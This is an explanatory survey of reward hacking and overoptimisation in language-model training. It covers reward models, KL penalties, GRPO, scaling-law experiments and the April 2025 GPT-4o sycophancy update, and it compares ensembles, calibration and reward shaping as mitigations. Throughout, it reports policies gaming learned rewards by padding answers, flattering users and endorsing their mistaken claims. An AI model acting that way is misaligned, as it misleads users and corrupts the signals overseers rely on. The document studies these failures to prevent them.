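# Reward hacking of learned reward models, and whether intrinsic rewards avoid it

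## Reward models, reward hacking and intrinsic rewards

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software in which the program acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups, which raise its score, instead of following the track as the designers intended.

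The same problem arises late in the training of language models. After training on internet text, a model continues a prompt rather than answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Developers turn a model like this into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning, which requires a numerical score for every answer. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so developers usually use a reward model, a separate network that learns from human judgements to score answers.

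The reward model's score is a proxy for quality, and a language model can learn to score well without getting better. Some researchers therefore propose dropping the reward model and using a signal from the language model itself as the reward, such as its own confidence.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model learns from human choices. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this is often easier than getting an expert to write a good answer. The reward model has to turn these choices into a score for any single answer.

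The standard bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

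Fitting means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so most of the correction goes to pairs that the network has in the wrong order. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. In the default design that Lambert describes, this layer reads the model's internal state at the last token (a word or a piece of one) and outputs a single number.

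The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction. A more serious limit is that people compared only the kinds of answers some language model was writing at the time, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores answers unlike those.

### Training against the score

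Now the language model itself goes into training. Researchers call it the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy should earn a high score without straying too far from where it started, and the usual objective says so directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

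The first term is the average score, and the second is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the initial policy. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy more often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

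This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy π\* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. π\* maximizes the objective because the objective can be rewritten as −β times the divergence between π and π\*, plus a term that does not depend on π, and a divergence is smallest when its two distributions are identical.

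Suppose there are only two possible answers. The reference model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.8 and B's becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, so after renormalising B has a probability of 40%. With β = 0.5, B's probability is 65%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.98%. These probabilities are the same whether B is really the better answer or the reward model scores it too high. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

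Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real model, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer, so training approximates it by sampling. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute and which most work on intrinsic rewards has since adopted. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, called rollouts, and grades each one against the rest of the group.

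If four rollouts score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is about 0.61. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the tokens of the first rollout more likely and those of the last two less likely. The second rollout's score equals the mean, so its advantage neither raises nor lowers the probability of its tokens. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability. The KL penalty is a separate term, which some versions leave out, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

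Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a trivial difference in score can affect the update as much as a large one. Scores of 0.502, 0.501, 0.5005 and 0.5005 produce practically the same four advantages as the scores above, since the advantages depend only on the scores' ranking and relative spacing. When all four scores are equal, the advantages are all zero and the scores have no effect on the update.

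GRPO also works with any source of scores. The *DeepSeekMath* run took them from a learned reward model. For problems with a known answer, the simplest alternative is a reward of 1 if the rollout's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if not, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used the model's own confidence as the score and kept the rest of the algorithm.

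### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking is hard to define precisely. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition, which compares a proxy reward with the true reward before any training takes place. The proxy is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the second robot. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible.

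The robot in that example follows fixed plans. When policies can be random, as a language model's are, the condition is almost impossible to meet. A proxy is then safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. By this standard practically every useful proxy is hackable, but the standard does not predict when harm will occur.

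Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which is roughly why someone would have chosen that proxy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. The correlation requirement means that optimising the negative of what one wants does not count as hacking.

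For language models, a looser definition of reward hacking is more common and more useful. A policy hacks the reward when it raises the proxy reward by means that do not raise true quality, or that lower it. Overoptimisation is the period of training when the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the term for the point where optimising too hard against a learned reward model starts to hurt the real objective. Finding that point requires a measure of true quality, and human labels are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers. Its score, the gold reward, first rose and then fell in their runs.

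Reward hacking and overoptimisation are different, although the literature often merges the terms, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats them as synonyms. A policy might learn to solve more problems and also to pad its answers, because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. The padding is a hack, but if overall quality is still rising, there is no overoptimisation. If true quality instead starts at 50, rises to 60 and falls to 55 while the proxy rises throughout, the fall from 60 to 55 is overoptimisation. It is also hacking in the loose sense, but not by the test of Laidlaw and colleagues, because 55 is still above the starting point.

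### Where a reward can come from

Most rewards now used on language models can be sorted by whether a human labeled anything and whether the signal comes from the model being trained.

| Reward | Human label? | Computed from the model itself? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Yes, which answer is better | No | A separate network's score |
| Verifiable reward with a reference answer | Yes, the right answer | No | 1 if the final answer matches |
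| Label-free external check | No | No | A proof checker accepts the proof |
| Intrinsic reward | No | Yes | The model's confidence in its answer |

The first two rows have the same answers to both questions but differ in how answers are scored. One uses a learned reward model, which has to estimate scores for new answers, while the other mechanically matches each answer against a reference. Replacing the human labellers with another AI system changes the reward model's row little, because the scores still come from a learned network, though one that now reflects the labelling system's errors.

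The third row is easy to confuse with the fourth because neither uses labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by where the signal originates. Finding the integral of a function can be hard, but checking a proposed integral numerically takes little computation, and the resulting signal comes from outside the model. Compilers, proof checkers and rewards that score a model's predictions against existing text also provide external signals.

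The table leaves out signals that rest on human labels and also come from the model itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives an example. It trains a policy directly on human comparisons and shows that the policy's own probabilities, measured against the reference model's, then act as a reward. This removes the separate reward network, but the reward still depends on human judgement.

Intrinsic rewards come in three kinds. A confidence reward pays a rollout for how sure the model was of the tokens it wrote; the best-known version, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from an even spread over the vocabulary. An agreement reward pays a rollout for reaching the same answer as the model's other rollouts, most simply by majority vote. A hidden-state reward pays for some geometric property of the vectors that the network computes internally while it processes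 or writes an answer. The classification in He and colleagues has only the first two; the definition in Zhao and colleagues, a signal drawn from the model's "internal state or computation", has room for all three. (In older reinforcement learning "intrinsic reward" meant a bonus for curiosity or novelty, which is a different use.)

An intrinsic reward is attractive because it doesn't rely on a learned reward model, which has errors that a policy can exploit. Training is in effect a search for whatever scores well, including outputs that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues used an intrinsic reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model without reference answers, and it scored within a few points of a model trained with them.

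But confidence is a proxy too. It is useful as a reward only because it tends to correlate with correctness in the model before training, and Laidlaw and colleagues require this kind of correlation of a proxy that can later be hacked. The exact solution given earlier holds for any fixed reward, so if the majority answer is wrong, a majority-vote reward increases the probability of a wrong answer. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own majority votes and found that the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that human feedback, AI feedback and mechanical checks are all imperfect proxies for what people want and that strong optimisation exploits the flaws in each, so the source of a reward is not the root of the problem. If that also holds for intrinsic rewards, removing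 the learned judge may only mean that training exploits the model's own errors instead of the judge's.

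## Why a learned reward model fails under optimisation

A reward model can rank answers well on held-out comparisons and still be a bad target for training, because those comparisons use existing answers. During training, the policy keeps writing new answers and shifts towards whatever scores highest. Some causes of this failure are specific to learned reward models, and others apply to any imperfect measure.

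### Selecting for error

Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error unrelated to quality. The highest-scoring of a hundred sampled answers is probably good, but its score is probably also too high, because a positive error raises an answer's score just as real quality does.

Gao and colleagues give the exact split for the case where quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero:

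$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=s] \;=\; s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If error and quality have equal variance, on average half of the score gained by selection is error. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the same answer is on average only 1 point better. Researchers call this effect regressional Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

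Under this mechanism alone, expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly, so further optimisation always helps a little. A policy that gets worse while its score improves needs a different explanation.

### Moving away from the data

As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like the ones people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate further.

Suppose, for example, that every answer in the comparison data has between 50 and 300 words, and the longer answer is usually better. A network can fit those comparisons well by learning that longer is better. The data doesn't show that this rule stops working at 1,000 words, so a policy that writes 1,000 words gets a high score for an answer nobody would want. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments they saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

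The reward model scores some strange answers too high and others too low. These errors might roughly cancel in a random sample, but training makes the overrated answers more common and the underrated ones rarer.

### Features that go along with quality

Length can mislead a reward model even within the range of its training data. Longer answers may win comparisons because they tend to contain more information. A model that has learned to reward length itself will also reward padding, which adds no information.

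Several features of this kind occur together in preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that annotators disproportionately choose longer answers and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer they choose. The second finding comes from Sharma and colleagues. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they also observed sycophancy in several production assistants, which told users what they already believed instead of what was true.

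Annotators' biases explain only part of the failure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers, for instance by making them vaguer or adding jargon, and compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered versions. Their preferences diverged by more than 50% on vagueness and jargon, but by only about 15% on structured formatting. General language models used as judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people, which suggests that replacing human labellers with an AI judge could make flattery worse.

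A small bias in the reward model can become a large one in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when this happens. To a first approximation, whether the policy comes to agree with the user more or less depends on the covariance, under the starting policy, between agreeing with the user and the learned reward. In the simplest case, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than the others.

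The exact solution of the training objective shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers endorse a user's mistaken claim, and the reward model scores those answers half a point above the rest. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the optimal policy endorses the claim 29% of the time. With the same reward model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy endorses it 97% of the time.

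*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated features, penalising one redirects optimisation to the others, and that after a correction for length it is most likely to shift to flattery and expressed confidence. Length also carries some real information about what annotators prefer. The paper cites work in which two methods of correcting for length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

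### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary written instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using a policy with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, and tracked the policy's proxy and gold scores.

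They optimised using reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization, and using best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but it does change the distribution of answers. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

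One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on a single question jump around like this, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

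Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and set the initial policy's gold reward to zero. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold reward are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both formulas, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly losses build up as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both coefficients differ by method and reward model. This β is separate from the KL penalty coefficient, which is also written β.

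If α = 1 and β = 0.4 in reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The gold reward therefore peaks at d ≈ 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20, where it equals 4.48 × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 1.8.

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

At d ≈ 12.2 the policy is back to its starting quality. Someone watching only the proxy score would not notice, because in the experiments it kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

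Larger proxy models did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to d ≈ 10.3 and raises it to about 3.1. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so it is very sensitive to both coefficients.

Gao and colleagues use the mechanisms above to interpret the two coefficients. α reflects selection on error, which makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy from the start. The β term probably comes mainly from distribution shift, which gets worse with distance. They didn't test this interpretation of the fitted curves separately.

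More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000; with fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

Surprisingly, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and improved less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

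KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and more to cause the same harm. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the gold scores still followed the formula's predictions. The experimental setting raises larger doubts. The gold model is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that a person would notice. The experiment also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want. The policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately,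 so Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that could.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 formulas describe how far a policy can be optimised against a given proxy, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the formulas' coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* in September 2026.

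Their theory treats the true reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log m). A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and, in this model, carries no information about any others. That limits what anyone can gain from the data, whatever the training method. A separate limit comes from the KL budget K, the furthest the policy may move from the reference. Together they give

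$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. A KL budget well below log M leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while one well above it can't bring any further gain and only exposes the policy to the proxy's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On this account, the ceiling rises very slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but, ignoring constants, raises the ceiling by only 41%.

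To test the rule, Aouad and his co-authors used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 57% for a straight line in M.

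However, a curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the case for the square root rests more on theory than on measurement. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit better by a statistically significant margin when the labels were free of noise. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly looser but the curves kept the same general shape.

Under the new law, the safe distance for a training run depends predictably on the dataset. The law does not replace the old curve, because its formula levels off as K grows and never turns down. In the construction that attains the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and its average score under any policy equals the average true reward, so optimising it harder can't reduce the true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured presumably comes from how real networks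 extrapolate, which this idealisation leaves out. The 2026 experiments were also limited to choosing among, or reweighting, answers from a fixed model, with no policy training or human labels.

### The same curve without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization and related methods remove the reward network but keep the human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three of these methods, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They had GPT-4 judge how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

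As divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with loose constraints often did best about a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model started to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the three methods. IPO uses a squared loss to keep the gap between the chosen and rejected answers near a fixed margin.

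The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the curve has a logarithmic term. GPT-4's verdicts are also a proxy for quality and may be biased.

This happens even though there is no reward network to give high scores to strange answers. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One annotator preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody looked at C. If the reference model gives all three equally often, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely. The policy could split evenly between A and B, or it could answer C almost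 every time and give A and B equally rarely.

Real preference data covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so a model can easily put probability on answers that nobody has judged. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods put substantial probability on sequences outside the data. The weaker models' implied rewards also tracked answer length, a surface feature, much more closely than the stronger models' did, and correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation. The direct methods remove the separate network but still have to extrapolate from a limited set of comparisons.

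### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score. The penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, set out. It concerns reward errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers:

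1. Under the reference policy, let the proxy score average zero, and let the chance of a score above t be 1/t³ for large t. This is a heavy tail.
2. Pick a high threshold t. Build a new policy that gives answers scoring above t with a total probability of 10/t, keeping their relative odds, and makes all other answers slightly less likely to compensate.
3. The average proxy score rises by at least about 10, because the policy now collects a score of more than t with probability 10/t.
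4. The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) × log(10t²). For t = 1,000 that is about 0.16, and for t = 1,000,000 it is about 0.0003.

A large enough t gives the same gain in score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and the same construction works for a gain of 10,000. True quality hardly changes, provided its own distribution has a light tail, because the new policy behaves almost exactly like the old one except that it very rarely gives an answer with an enormous, undeserved score.

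The trick fails when the scores have a light tail. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), step 4 would give a divergence of about 10 no matter how high the threshold was. A cap on divergence would therefore also cap the score.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but leaves open whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow large in practice. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by sampling tens of thousands of token sequences and by searching directly for sequences with extreme scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The best sequence the search found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13, but the policy would gain less than 0.03 points.

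Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the error isn't independent of quality, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

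In their example of errors that depend on quality, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes no errors on unusually good or bad answers, but its errors on middling ones have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the very highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting harder on the score brings expected quality closer to average.

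Any reward with a fixed maximum, such as a majority vote that gives a score of 0 or 1, avoids the heavy-tail problem. A bounded reward can still have dependent errors, because it can be wrong more often on some kinds of answers than on others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, reached a very large number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began rolling out on 24 April and made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

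The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

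Before release, the new model did well in offline evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation among its release checks and released the model because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained on a reward that favours flattery as a way to get good ratings will tend to look like an improvement by that measure.

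OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the new signal from the update. The account therefore supports user ratings as a contributing cause, but not as the only one. It also doesn't show the rise and fall characteristic of overoptimisation. Still, the failure differs in kind from the one in the 2022 experiment. The thumbs-up ratings came from actual users and were themselves a flawed proxy, so a more accurate model of them would presumably have learned the same lean towards agreement.

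### Faults of learned judges and faults of all proxies

Two of the weaknesses above come from the way developers build reward models. The first is finite data, which explains why proxies trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons were nearly useless, why the achievable gain in the 2026 theory depends on log M, and why scores become unreliable on answers unlike those that people compared. The second is that the reward model's weights normally stay frozen while the policy changes. An answer that the reward model overrates at the start of training is still overrated at the end, so the policy can keep moving towards it. Developers can address both weaknesses with fresh comparisons, retraining or an ensemble of several reward models. Intrinsic rewards can also come from frozen weights, as when a frozen copy of the policy supplies a confidence score.

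Selection on error happens whenever a score differs from quality and something selects for high scores, even if neither of these conditions holds. The same is true of selection for features that merely accompany quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case where answers grew longer under GRPO when the reward came from a written rubric instead of a reward model trained on preferences. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria for including particular content, and longer answers met more of them.

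A proxy can also fail because it leaves out part of what people want. Wang and colleagues describe every reward as a compression of what people want, in which quite different answers receive the same score. For example, a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. The check grades the number correctly, and more data would not change the result.

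Rewarding a model for its own confidence removes the comparison data, and also removes the frozen judge if the confidence comes from the policy's current weights. Optimisation still selects for errors in the reward. The mildest form of this selection assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful here too because the same network produces a wrong answer and scores it.

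## The case for repairing the reward model

An intrinsic reward can't add information about what people want that isn't already in the model's weights. Suppose a model gives a slanted answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user wants the neutral one. Majority voting would reward the slanted answer, and a confidence reward probably would too, but a human comparing the two would favor the neutral one.

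The best argument for keeping a learned reward model is that human judgements may carry information that the model being trained lacks. If they do, discarding the reward model would lose that information, so exploitation is a reason to make the reward model harder to exploit.

### Scoring pessimistically with several reward models

Several reward models can score the same answer. If their errors differ, disagreement between them is a sign that at least one is wrong. Suppose five reward models give a padded answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give a concise answer 1.5. The padded answer wins if the reward is the average score, by 2 to 1.5. It loses if the reward is the lowest score, by 1 to 1.5. It also loses if the reward is the average minus half the variance, because its variance of 4 reduces its reward to 0.

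In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules. They repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time. The five reward models in each ensemble shared their training data and differed only in their random seeds.

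In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. With the two pessimistic rules, the gold reward never fell as n increased, even at n = 12,500, but averaging led to overoptimisation on noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring alone only reduced the decline, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the final gold reward.

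Results with real human preferences were less encouraging. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

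At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they used the reward models to choose among sampled summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries chosen by an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

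Ensembles did not correct errors that every member made. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. If all five reward models overrate lists by one point, the lowest score is also one point too high and the variance is zero, so a pessimistic ensemble cannot correct the error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

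The two studies' results probably differ because of their labels. Random flips contain no pattern that all five networks could learn, whereas human annotations contain several.

Later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring heads on one shared network, and gold reward fell less than with a single model. According to the review of earlier methods in *UMM-RM* (2025), giving each member its own small set of adapted weights works better against reward hacking than giving it only its own head. Other designs average the weights of several reward models into one, or send each answer to a few specialised subnetworks, though using subnetworks usually makes scoring slower. Going by Eisenstein's results, members that share a network should also have more errors in common.

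### Limiting what a high score can gain

A ceiling on the reward limits the damage from any single error. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the exact solution of the training objective can't raise the odds of one answer against another by more than a factor of exp(B/β).

Calibration is one way to impose a ceiling. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces an answer's raw score with the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. If the best reference answer scores 5, then answers scoring 6 and 60 both receive a reward of 1, so the policy gains nothing by searching for the higher-scoring one. Calibration also puts prompts with very different score ranges on one scale. Balashankar and colleagues report that it reduces reward hacking. They add a further adjustment for models that will be used with best-of-n sampling or that must withstand repeated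 attempts to elicit harmful answers. With this adjustment, their method improved win rates in those uses by 3 to 8% over other methods.

Calibration keeps the reward model's ranking, however. If a flattering answer outranked an honest one before, it still does.

Reward shaping can also change how strongly the reward separates good answers from bad ones. The slanted model at the start of this section comes from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026). If the neutral answer is worth 2 to the user and the slanted one 1, optimising those values with β = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability from 10% to only 23%, because the KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With the same β, rewards of 3 for the neutral answer and 0 for the slanted one raise it to 69%.

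Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that, for a given ceiling B, the best reward for the user is B for every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it. The threshold differs by prompt and equals the average value the resulting policy delivers, which is 1.69 in the example. They tested this by steering a fixed model as it wrote, without reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged the results at least as good as those of each competing method in more than 66% of comparisons, averaged across settings.

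The proof assumes the user's true values are known, but a learned reward model only estimates them. If the reward model ranked the two answers in the wrong order, training on the unshaped reward would raise the policy's rate of giving the slanted answer from 90% to 96%, and training on the shaped reward would raise it to over 99%. A threshold makes the policy follow the reward model's ranking more closely, which helps only where that ranking is correct.

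### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

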